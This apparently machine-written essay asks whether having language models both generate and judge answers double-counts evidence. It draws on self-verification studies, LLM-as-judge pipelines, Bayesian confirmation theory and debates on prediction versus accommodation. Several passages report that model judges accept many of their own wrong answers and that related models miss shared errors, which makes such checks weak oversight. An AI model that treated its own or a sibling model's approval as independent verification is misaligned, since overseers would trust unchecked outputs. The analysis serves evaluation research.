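# Does using AI models to both propose and evaluate outputs double-count evidence?

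## What does it mean for an AI model to grade its own answers?

Developers often use language models to judge answers written by language models. The model that produces an answer is called the generator. The model that scores, accepts or rejects it is called the judge, and the judge's output is called the verdict. Often the same model fills both roles, or two models from the same company do. Checking answers this way costs far less than expert review, but it is unclear how much the verdict adds to the evidence for an answer, because whatever caused the generator to make a mistake may also cause the judge to miss it.

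In a self-check, the same model answers a question and then judges that answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran a simple version of this on medical images. They gave a model an image and a question about it, such as which side of the body a finding is on, and recorded the answer. They then asked the same model, in a fresh context (a new session with no trace of the first), whether the recorded answer was correct. The new session contained the image, the question and the recorded answer, but not the reference answer, which the researchers used only to sort right answers from wrong ones.

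Whether the resulting "yes" should make a reader more confident in the answer depends on how often the model also outputs "yes" for wrong answers. The six models in the study, tested on five sets of medical questions, accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average.

Self-checks do not always go so badly. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a system for proving open mathematical problems in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the proofs, in separate sessions. The judge accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the mathematicians who had posed the problems agreed with all 17. The sample is small, and even if one accepted proof in seven were wrong, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no errors in 17. Still, the result is far from 71%. Separate sessions cannot fully explain it, because An and colleagues also used one model in separate calls in their earliest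 attempts, and the judge often missed subtle flaws.

### Where pipelines use such verdicts

In self-critique and revision, the generator rewrites its answer to address the problems the judge reports, until the judge reports no more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes one such loop, a proving system called Rethlas. Its generator keeps a continuous record of its attempts and dead ends, while its judge starts afresh for every draft and sees only the proof and its references. The judge accepts a proof only if it finds no critical errors and no gaps. Loops of this kind can raise performance a good deal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites one that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, well above what the same models managed without it.

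A pipeline can also generate several answers and show only the one the judge picks as best. In QED, for example, a selector reads all the candidate proofs together with their verification reports and keeps one.

Model-graded evaluations use a model's verdicts to measure how good a system is. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that score one output at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list, with or without a reference answer. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns of "circular judgments", where the model that wrote a text also scores it and may inflate the result. It notes that this can happen by accident when the generator and judge share an underlying model or have similar prompts.

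Developers also use the judge's scores in reinforcement learning, where they turn each score into a reward and adjust the generator to produce more outputs that score well. An error in the judge then affects both the current generator's grade and the training of the next one. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this use alongside comparing models and filtering machine-written training data.

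Finally, a panel of judges can vote or debate. The judges may be different models, or the same model sampled many times. They may also be related judges, which share weights, model family, training data or developer with the generator. A panel of related judges can look more varied than it is.

### What makes a verdict evidence

According to Maher's *Confirmation Theory*, many philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. In this sense, a model's "yes" to its own answer would have to raise the probability that the answer is correct. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that someone who learns a piece of evidence should replace the prior with the probability of the hypothesis given that evidence, and that the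 evidence must include everything newly learned. This condition matters for double-counting because someone who learns that a second witness agrees with the first, and was repeating the first, must take both facts into account.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge in town is closed, and then a newspaper reports that it is closed. The newspaper had an 80% chance of reporting this if the bridge were closed and a 20% chance if it were open. Dividing 80% by 20% gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls this ratio the "Bayes factor" and uses it to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. The reader updates by multiplying the odds that the bridge is closed by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

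For a judge's "yes" the two numbers are the true acceptance rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

posterior odds = prior odds × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

A judge that accepts everything has a perfect true acceptance rate and a ratio of exactly 1, so its approval carries no information. The medical models came close to this. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the averages that Jin and colleagues publish imply that the models accepted about 81% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. The ratio is 1.09, so a "yes" raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to about 52%. On SLAKE, the dataset where the models judged best, the ratio is about 1.29 and a "yes" raises the probability to 56%. A "no" from such a lenient judge is more informative than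 a "yes". On PathVQA, it lowers the probability from 50% to about 42%.

QED's 17 out of 17 instead measures how many accepted proofs held up. That figure depends on the generator as well as the judge, since a judge that accepted everything would still get a perfect score if the generator made no mistakes. QED's judge did reject 197 candidates, but its true acceptance rate, the share of sound proofs it accepted, can't be calculated without knowing how many of those 197 were sound.

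A model can also grade its answer with a probability instead of a simple yes or no. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small open models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct and measured the probability each model assigned to "True" rather than "False". For one seven-billion-parameter model on hard science questions, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 88.6% of the time. For a much smaller model, on questions written to tempt people into common misconceptions, the figure was 36.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, so high confidence from that model was, if anything, a reason to doubt the answer.

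If a second newspaper sends its own reporter, is as reliable as the first, and also reports that the bridge is closed, its story multiplies the odds by another factor of 4 and raises the probability from 50% to 80%. But if both papers printed the same agency report, then once the first had printed it, the second was going to print it whether or not the bridge was closed. The second story then has a ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 50%.

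You can multiply the two ratios only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the bridge is closed, knowing one paper's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Two good reporters will usually agree because both looked at the bridge, so agreement alone isn't evidence that the condition fails, but the condition does fail if they tend to be wrong together.

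We can apply the same test to models by asking whether one model's output helps predict the other's once we know whether the answer is right. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the author's identity hidden. Each model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each error was. So even among wrong answers, knowing which model wrote an answer helped predict the verdict. A false acceptance rate measured on other models' mistakes would therefore understate how often such a judge accepts its own.

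Repeated votes by one model can add information, but much less than the same number of conditionally independent votes would. Liu reports a comparison on 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions to hard mathematical problems, in which an openly available model acted as judge and could reject no more than 5% of the valid solutions. A single judgment caught 54.4% of the invalid solutions, and a vote among sixteen samples from the same model caught 69.2%. Sixteen conditionally independent judges with the single judge's error rates would have caught more than 99%. Shared weights are probably not the only cause of the shortfall, because some flaws are hard for any judge to see.

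### Two things that "double-counting" can mean

Double-counting means giving evidence too much weight by treating it as separate from evidence already used. When people say that a model grading its own answers double-counts evidence, they may mean either of two different mistakes.

When an AI model grades its own answers, the same data can be used twice. Suppose a model reads a scan and proposes the diagnosis that best fits it, and a model acting as judge then approves the diagnosis because it fits the scan. The scan has been used both to form the diagnosis and to support it. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a claim less strongly when it was also used to form that claim.

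The other mistake concerns sources. As in the newspaper example, someone consults one source twice and believes they have heard from two. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment on this mistake. Participants estimated an unknown number and were paid for accuracy. In one round, the true number was 250, and four computers each drew an unbiased signal of it: 179, 295, 288 and 277. One group saw messages equivalent to those four numbers. The other group saw the first number, 179, and then three averages, each combining 179 with one of the remaining signals. Both groups had the same information, and the best estimate for both was the average of the four signals, about 260. Anyone who simply averaged the second set of messages would arrive at 219, because the first computer's number would get five-eighths of the weight instead of a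 quarter.

The participants knew exactly how the computers produced the messages. Most either corrected for the overlap almost fully or ignored it almost fully, and on average they gave the shared signal too much weight. The error nearly vanished when Enke and Zimmermann cut the problem down to two messages. It partly returned when the researchers added messages without making the arithmetic harder, which suggests that people mainly fail to notice a shared source among many reports.

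Readers can also notice the shared source and still not discount it. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people invented news articles about Japan's economy. Readers who saw four optimistic articles citing four different experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve than readers who saw one optimistic and one pessimistic article. When all four articles cited the same expert, the gain was still 13 points, although the readers could mostly name whom the articles had cited. This could be reasonable, because four journalists who choose the same expert may each have checked the expert's credentials. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students, who could not have verified the claims, and the two four-article groups ended up one point apart.

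Something similar can happen when a mathematician collects reviews from related models. Liu describes a manuscript in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro had repaired an error in the proof. Three reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex then found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests each one, later found an error that broke the proof. The example shows that three clean reviews from one company's models need not count as three independent reviews. It cannot show how often this happens, because Liu works on OSVerify and chose the example.

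A check can reuse the same data without reusing the same source, or the reverse. A radiologist who looks at a scan that a model has already read is a new source working from the same data. She may catch a misreading, but probably not a blemish in the image that looks like disease. When a model writes a program, runs it on fresh inputs and reads the results, the source is the same and the data are new. The self-check on medical images reused both the image and the model, so it is open to both objections, and answering one need not answer the other. There may be nothing wrong with checking a diagnosis against the scan that suggested it, while a copied newspaper story adds no evidence however carefully one reads it. A second run of a model is also not quite like a copied story, because the model works through the question again and can reach a different conclusion, as the medical models did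 when they rejected 29% of their wrong answers.

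## When does evidence count for less because a claim was built to fit it?

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates a fact if someone designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without being designed to. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. For example, a diagnosis chosen to fit a scan only accommodates the scan. A predictivist would give more weight to a later test result that the diagnosis predicted.

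Douglas and Magnus illustrate the intuition with three imaginary scientists in *State of the field*. The first uses her theory to predict the result of an experiment, runs it and is right. The second runs the experiment first and changes her theory to match. The third does the same in secret, then announces the result as a prediction and repeats the experiment in public. Most people would say the third scientist has cheated. But if accommodating a known result supports a theory as well as predicting it does, she lied only about the order of events, and her theory has all the support she claims for it.

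### Whewell, Mill and the move to use-novelty

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, scientists disagreed about theories that explain observations by things we can't observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), critics complained that people could always adjust such a theory to fit the data. William Whewell pointed out that some of these theories had also predicted surprising facts. He thought they couldn't have done this by chance, so they must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them.

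John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why it seems real. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, such as an established theory that implies it, whereas a hypothesis proposed because it fits the data may have no other support. If both hypotheses fit, the earlier one is better supported because of that reason, and a guess made without one gains no support from having come first.

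Colin Howson later put this argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival theories each have a probability of 30%, and that one of them entails the result of an experiment. The other contains an adjustable number with ten equally probable settings, only one of which entails the result, so the version with that setting starts with a probability of 3%. When the result comes in, that version is still a tenth as probable as the first theory, so the first theory gets no extra credit for predicting the result. The adjustable theory as a whole does become less probable relative to its rival, because nine of its ten versions entailed something else. But that depends on the content of the two theories, and it would be just as true if both had been proposed after the experiment.

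Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who both put prediction at the centre of scientific method, counted a fact as a prediction only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This makes the strength of evidence depend on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain. General relativity explained the drift, and Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory. It would be odd to give relativity less credit because astronomers had measured the drift before the theory appeared.

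Elie Zahar drew on this case in 1973 to argue that what matters is how the theory came about. In 1982 Michael Gardner distinguished the idea that most philosophers now use. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, regardless of when the evidence was discovered. Roger White similarly says that a theory predicts a fact if it entails the fact, the fact is true and nobody constructed the theory to entail it. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) starts from White's definition.

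Whether a theorist used a piece of evidence to build a theory is harder to check than when the evidence was discovered. As Douglas and Magnus note, scholars have disagreed even about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. Jarrett Leplin raised the more basic objection that a theorist's hopes and intentions seem to have no bearing on whether her theory is true.

### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

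Ronald Giere took the strictest position, arguing in 1984 that if scientists used known facts to construct a model, the fit between the model and those facts is no evidence for the model, because the facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. Once we have a result, it either contradicts a given hypothesis or it doesn't, and chance plays no part. But the experiment could have produced a different result, one that contradicts the hypothesis we now hold.

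Howson's counterexample is an urn with black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, and then proposes that the urn's share of black tickets is close to the share she drew. If she drew 620 black tickets in 1,000 draws, she would propose 62%, give or take about three points. She built this hypothesis from the draws, yet they support it very well. It helps that she knows every draw has the same chance of producing a black ticket, so there is only one unknown number, and 1,000 draws are enough to estimate it.

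Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives another reason to reject Giere's view. Suppose a theory has predicted a long series of results, and scientists then revise it to cover one more. On Giere's view, the revised theory has no support because they designed it to fit every result, while the old theory keeps all the support it had, even though it doesn't cover the latest result.

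The person with the urn uses the draws both to find a hypothesis and to support it, but she does not give them too much weight. Thinking of a hypothesis doesn't raise its probability, so the draws raise it only once. *Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) explains that someone who follows the Bayesian rule for updating probabilities doesn't need two steps. She starts with a probability for every possible share of black tickets, and the draws raise some of these probabilities and lower others. She would be double-counting only if she then raised the probability of the most probable share again because it fits the draws well.

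### Free parameters

John Worrall helped develop the idea of use-novelty, but he came to think that a theory's structure matters more than its history. A scientific theory usually has a core and some free parameters, which are numbers that the core leaves open and scientists set from data. In one of his examples, the wave theory of light, the core is that light is a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium. This leaves open the wavelength of, say, light from a sodium lamp, which a physicist can calculate from the pattern of bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits.

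According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall calls this pattern's support conditional. The pattern supports the claim that sodium light is a wave of a certain length, but only if we have other reasons to think that light is a wave. The spacing of the fringes doesn't by itself support the wave theory, because if the spacing had been different, the physicist would have calculated a different wavelength. Suppose she then sends the same light through a single slit. With the wavelength already set, the theory entails a particular pattern, and if that pattern appears, it supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

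This account also answers Leplin's objection, because Worrall asks whether a theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, not whether she happened to use it. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. If the Earth is a planet that overtakes other planets, as Copernicus held, this follows without any adjustment. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to match. So the backward motion supports Copernicus's core theory and not Ptolemy's, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, objects that Worrall presents this account and his earlier view as one, although they conflict. If free parameters are what counts, how a scientist arrived at the theory is irrelevant.

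Steele and Werndl try out Worrall's rule on a small example. Two formulas relate a quantity z to x and y, and each has three free parameters:

z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Three measurements are enough to set the parameters. Suppose that z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, that it is 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and that it is 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. The formulas then become:

z = −2x + 4y

z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7

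Both formulas fit all three measurements exactly. In a fourth measurement, z is 10 when x = 3 and y = 4. The formula without the square gives −6 + 16 = 10, which is right. The formula with the square gives about 11.1, so the measurement refutes it.

Worrall's rule works perfectly here. The measurements that set the parameters give no reason to prefer either formula, and the fourth measurement decides between them. But Steele and Werndl had to assume that the measurements contain no error and that every version of either formula was equally probable at the start. Real measurements do contain error, so none of them refutes any version for certain, and the scientist never finishes setting the parameters and moves on to testing. Each new measurement may both shift the parameters and favour one formula over the other.

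A straight line has two free parameters, so it can pass through any two points but not through every set of three. If three measurements fall almost exactly on a line, the close fit is evidence that the relationship is linear even if a scientist used all three to draw the line, because three scattered points would seldom line up. Steele and Werndl report that Gerhard Schurz has made the general point that a good fit can support a theory even when the same data set its parameters, if the theory could have fitted only some of the possible data. Worrall's examples all involve theories that scientists could have fitted to any data.

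In 2007, Willett and colleagues made an inference of this kind to explain why the air near the Earth's surface had become more humid between 1973 and 2003. They used a climate model with two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of the response to human influences and one for the response to natural influences. From the humidity records, they estimated these numbers at 1.12 and 2.22, with margins of error that excluded zero for both. So the same records were used to estimate the strength of the human influence and as evidence against a model with no human influence. This is an ordinary statistical test, but a general ban on double-counting would rule it out. Steele and Werndl conclude that none of the main theories of confirmation supports such a ban.

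Steele and Werndl don't conclude that reusing data is always harmless. A formula with more free parameters can fit random errors in the data, which statisticians call overfitting, and it then looks more accurate than it is. Statisticians have ways to correct for this. In one of Steele and Werndl's examples, a statistician uses six measurements to choose between a formula that uses x and y and a simpler one that uses only x. With a method called cross-validation, she leaves out one measurement, fits each formula to the other five and records how far it misses the one she left out. She repeats this for each measurement. The formula with x and y misses by 19.0 on average and the simpler one by 13.8, so she chooses the simpler one, although the other fits the six measurements more closely. She then sets its parameters using all six. Each test used a measurement that was left out of the fit being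 tested, but by the end she has used every measurement both to choose the formula and to set its parameters.

Another method, the Akaike information criterion, leaves out no data. It scores a formula on the same data that set its parameters, then adds a penalty of p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1)) for n measurements and p parameters. Lower scores are better. In the example, the two formulas fit almost equally well, with 3.64 for the one with x and y and 3.65 for the simpler one. The penalties are 1.50 for three parameters and 0.67 for two, so the simpler formula again has the better score. Steele and Werndl interpret the penalty as a correction for having already used the data.

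### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo has tried to say in general when reuse weakens evidence. In her view, data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, defines such a test by two conditions:

(i) the data fit the hypothesis, and

(ii) the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

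Suppose a teacher calculates her students' average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and then proposes that the class average is the number she got. If the average were some other number, this hypothesis would not match the scores, so it has passed the most severe test possible. Yet she would have found a hypothesis that fitted no matter what the scores were. That is true of every hypothesis that someone constructs to fit data, and Giere took it to show that the fit is worthless. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, argues that Giere and others treat "no matter what the data are" as if it meant "no matter if the hypothesis is true or false", and that only the latter makes a test worthless.

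Mayo used to think that scientists should state their hypotheses in advance. She changed her mind after someone dented her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, found one nearby, and got the police to make its driver back into her car. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The paint was new evidence, but she used the dent twice, first to pick out a suspect and then as evidence against him. This was reasonable because few innocent drivers would have had a car that matched so well.

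Mayo's example of harmful reuse is a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers compared many features of infant care, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and how well the children adjusted to school. They found several strong correlations, but they had made so many comparisons that some were likely to look strong by chance.

In Mayo's version of the example, researchers compare adolescents who were breast-fed with those who were not, on 20 traits. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there isn't one. If there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one comparison will show a difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who looks through all 20 and reports only the most striking difference can present it as a result with a 5% chance of error, even though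 her procedure had about a 64% chance of producing a difference to report if none were real.

People can also use data to explain away a failure. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that ancient peoples had lived through catastrophes, and when a culture had left no record of them, he proposed that the whole culture had amnesia. Anyone who follows this rule will blame amnesia for every missing record, whether or not there was any. Astronomers also used data to protect a theory after the eclipse expeditions of 1919, which tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. One set of photographs seemed to contradict the prediction, and they discarded it, saying that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. In Mayo's view this was legitimate, because their methods of analysis could detect such a distortion and would not have found one in a sound set of photographs. The historical case is less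 clear than her use of it suggests, since Hudson has argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there were reasons at the time to doubt this explanation.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that Mayo's definition can't separate harmless reuse from harmful reuse. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres and proposes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She is good at measuring, so this should count as a severe test. But if we ask how likely she was to find a good fit with whatever width she proposed, she was certain to, so she fails, as does the researcher who searched through 20 traits. If we instead keep the hypothesis fixed, we ask how likely the tape was to show 150 if the desk was not between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. That was very unlikely, so Marsha passes. The researcher now passes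 too, because the one difference she reported had only a 5% chance of appearing if it wasn't real.

Mayo replies that this is a false dilemma. We should ask how likely the whole procedure is to produce a false hypothesis, including the step that picks the hypothesis. Marsha's procedure rarely produces one, because if the desk had been 200 centimetres wide, she would have proposed 200. The search through 20 traits often does.

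The harder problem is how to describe the procedure. If 20 teams each study one trait and only the team with a striking result publishes, it is unclear whether the procedure was one comparison or 20. Mayo concedes that describing the procedure can take work, and that there is often no clear way to calculate how reusing data changes the chance of error. Her view also implies that two researchers with the same data and the same hypothesis can have evidence of different strength. Philosophers who think that support depends only on the logical relation between data and hypothesis can't accept this.

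### What a successful prediction shows about the method

Patrick Maher defends prediction in a different way. In his example, someone watches 99 coin tosses that look random, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Someone else writes down the same 100 results before the coin is tossed, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, but most people would put more trust in the one written before the tosses.

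Maher's explanation is that the successful predictor probably has a reliable method. A guesser has one chance in 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, of getting 99 tosses right. Suppose we initially gave the predictor one chance in a billion billion of having a perfect method, and assumed she was otherwise guessing. After 99 successes, the odds that she has such a method are more than 600 billion to one. The person who copied down the results has shown no such ability, so her prediction for the hundredth toss is still a guess.

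Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the coin alternates between tails and heads. We would then trust both people about equally on the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that prediction matters in the original example because it reveals a pattern we couldn't see for ourselves. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

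White compares a theorist to an archer. If an archer hits a target, that is evidence that she aims well, unless someone painted the target around her arrow afterwards. Similarly, if a theory fits a fact that it was not designed to fit, that is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth. If she designed it to fit, the design already explains the success. White thinks this difference would matter even to someone who knew all the scientific evidence, because nobody can be sure how reliable our instruments and standards of judgement are. But Dellsén points out that if we already know that a theory came from a random process, a successful prediction does not show that the method was reliable.

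Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, apply similar reasoning to an invented murder case that closely follows a real one. The defendant had the victim's blood on his clothes, and a police officer saw him running from the scene. The defendant says he only witnessed the murder, and that the killer was a huge Samoan man. Blood from the scene contains an unknown person's DNA, with a profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations.

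How much this helps him depends on whether he knew about the DNA before he told his story. Mortera and Thompson assume a witness who saw a Samoan killer would say so in either case. They assume a guilty defendant would certainly tell this story if he knew about the DNA, but would have only a 5% chance of telling it if he didn't. So if he didn't know, his story favours a Samoan killer over the defendant by 20 to 1, and if he did know, it favours neither. Mortera and Thompson chose these probabilities by judgement, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. The story and the blood are the same in both cases, but a false story is more likely to match the blood if he knew about the DNA.

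### What most sides now accept

Few philosophers still defend Giere's position. Douglas and Magnus report that predictivists largely agree that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support. According to Dellsén, philosophers have widely criticised the view that prediction is better in itself, but they widely accept the weaker view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that counts in a theory's favour, such as a reliable method behind it.

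Hitchcock and Sober hold a view of this kind. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers from all of it. If we can examine both theories and calculate how well each balances fit against simplicity, it does not matter that only Penny made predictions. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no similar reason in Annie's case.

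Accommodation can have advantages too. Dellsén argues that a scientist who collected her data before she had a theory had no motive to fake the data to suit it. But when Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers, most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had predicted new facts, while the social scientists showed no such preference. This doesn't show that the preference is justified. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that predictivists of every kind have reason to support preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data.

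Most sides can agree that reusing evidence is a problem when it makes a false claim likely to pass. Marsha can use one measurement both to propose a width for her desk and to support it, because a wrong width would probably not have matched the tape measure. The researcher who searched 20 traits needs new data, or a correction for the number of comparisons, because she would probably have found something to report even if none of the differences were real.

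## Does the rule against double-counting apply to a reused model?

Philosophers formulated the rule against double-counting for theories and facts, so to apply it to a model that grades its own answers, we must first identify what corresponds to each part of the rule. In Mayo's account, those parts are a hypothesis, the data, and the procedure that uses the data to construct or select the hypothesis.

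In a self-check on a medical image, the hypothesis is that the recorded answer is correct, and the data are the image and the question. The generator, with its instructions and settings, is the procedure that produces the hypothesis from the data. If the pipeline produces several answers and keeps one, that choice is part of the procedure too. The judge then uses the same image to assess how well the answer fits.

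The model's training data also affect both steps. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and in a self-check the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. Suppose a model was trained on slides in which cancerous tissue happened to be stained darker, and it learned to associate dark staining with cancer. Given a dark slide of healthy tissue, it answers "cancer". If it is then asked whether that answer is right, it will probably output "yes", because the same association makes the answer look right. This closely resembles double-counting, since the answer would have seemed to fit the dark slide whether or not the tissue was cancerous.

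But a judge can use the same data to answer a different question. In one of Mayo's examples, a statistician uses a series of coin tosses to estimate how often the coin lands heads, then uses the same tosses to check whether each one was independent of the last. The estimate depends only on the number of heads, while the check depends on their order, such as how many identical results came in a row. Similarly, if a generator answers "left lung" on the assumption that a chest image hasn't been flipped left to right, a judge could use the same image to check that assumption.

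### How much of a model's success comes from its training

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most correct outputs of machine-learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction, even for inputs that were not in the training data. They trained a small image classifier on slides from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On other slides from that hospital, the classifier scored a randomly chosen cancerous patch of tissue higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 98% of the time. On slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, the figure was 94%.

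Pizzochero and Ratti count these successes as at least partly accommodation, even though nobody chose the model to give those answers for those slides. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for its answers to individual inputs. A new slide from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training slides, both the signs of cancer and the hospital's way of staining, so they count a correct answer as accommodation. A slide from the second hospital contains the signs of cancer but not the familiar stain, so they count a correct answer as a mixture of accommodation and prediction.

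They also measured the distance between each slide from the second hospital and the most similar training slides in the model's internal representation. On their scale, 0 means that a slide coincides with training slides and 1 means that it has nothing in common with them. When they used the ten nearest training slides, the median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. They repeated the test with ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter protein model, by hiding parts of 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after the model's training data. The median distance for its correct guesses was 0.17.

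A low score may reflect a failure of the model, which will represent two slides as similar if it misses an important difference between them. The correct answers had almost the same scores at both hospitals. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as support for their view, but it could mean that the score is barely sensitive to the change of hospital. Their definition is so broad that they have to explain why general relativity did not merely accommodate the bending of starlight, since earlier data already reflected the effects of gravity. They answer that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from the data, whereas a model's success on new inputs depends almost entirely on patterns in its training data.

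Even if they are right, accommodation doesn't make an answer unreliable. A classifier that does this well on one hospital's slides gives good evidence about the next slide from that hospital. Its success there can't show whether it relies on signs of cancer or on some quirk of the hospital's staining, because either would work. For this reason, Pizzochero and Ratti think success on data unlike the training data is better evidence of what a model has learned.

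Their argument has consequences for a judge trained on the same data as the generator, though they did not test one. If both models have learned to rely on the stain, they will agree on the first hospital's slides without revealing the problem. They may also make the same mistakes at the second hospital. The 94% figure is informative because pathologists had labelled the slides, and a second classifier with the same training could not have replaced them. The classifier was also wrong most often on unfamiliar slides, where a judge with the same training would probably be least able to help.

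### A verdict is a new output

The comparison with old evidence fits the verdict itself less well. The judge works through the question again and could output "no", so its verdict is more like a second reading from the same instrument than a fact someone has already used.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much repeated reports from one source are worth. In their simulation, each source issues three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source from 0 (the reports err independently) to 1 (they are exact copies). The table gives the value of three agreeing reports from one source and the probability that they are right, starting from a probability of 50%.

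| Correlation | Number of independent reports they are worth | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

A rule that counts each source only once is correct for copies but discards evidence in every other case. Shao and colleagues asked language models to combine reports, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and it made their answers worse. Without it, their probabilities were almost exactly right. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

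The prompt in this experiment included the numbers the models needed to work out how strongly the reports depended on each other. Most people who use a judge don't have those numbers.

### Does a model's verdict add any warrant?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) take a much stricter view in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They argue that a model's verdict on a model's claim adds no warrant to that claim, however good the models are. They define warrant as a chain of acceptable inferences that connects a claim to observations. A step adds warrant only if it introduces new observations or new validated rules of inference. A rule is validated if people have established it by external means, such as mathematical derivations and verified algorithms. This excludes "stochastic generation", meaning output produced partly by chance, as a language model's usually is.

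They call it "semantic laundering" when a system treats a weakly warranted claim as strongly warranted because it came through a trusted channel. In one example, an AI agent (a model that can use other software) uses an "expert" tool to diagnose a patient's symptoms. The tool is another language model, which returns a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records this diagnosis as an observation, as it would a laboratory result, and then allows the agent to state it as fact.

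Romanchuk and Bondar present a theorem according to which circular justification is inevitable in any system that meets three assumptions:

1. The system treats claims from the agent and claims from its tools as the same type of thing, and as interchangeable.
2. It accepts the results of tools as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
3. It decides whether to assert each claim, assert it conditionally or refuse to, and claims generated by a language model can influence this decision.

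To prove it, they imagine that an agent makes a claim and a tool containing a second model comments on it. The comment counts as an observation under the second assumption, and it can change the claim's status under the third. A model's output has therefore helped decide whether the system should accept a model's output, which they call circular.

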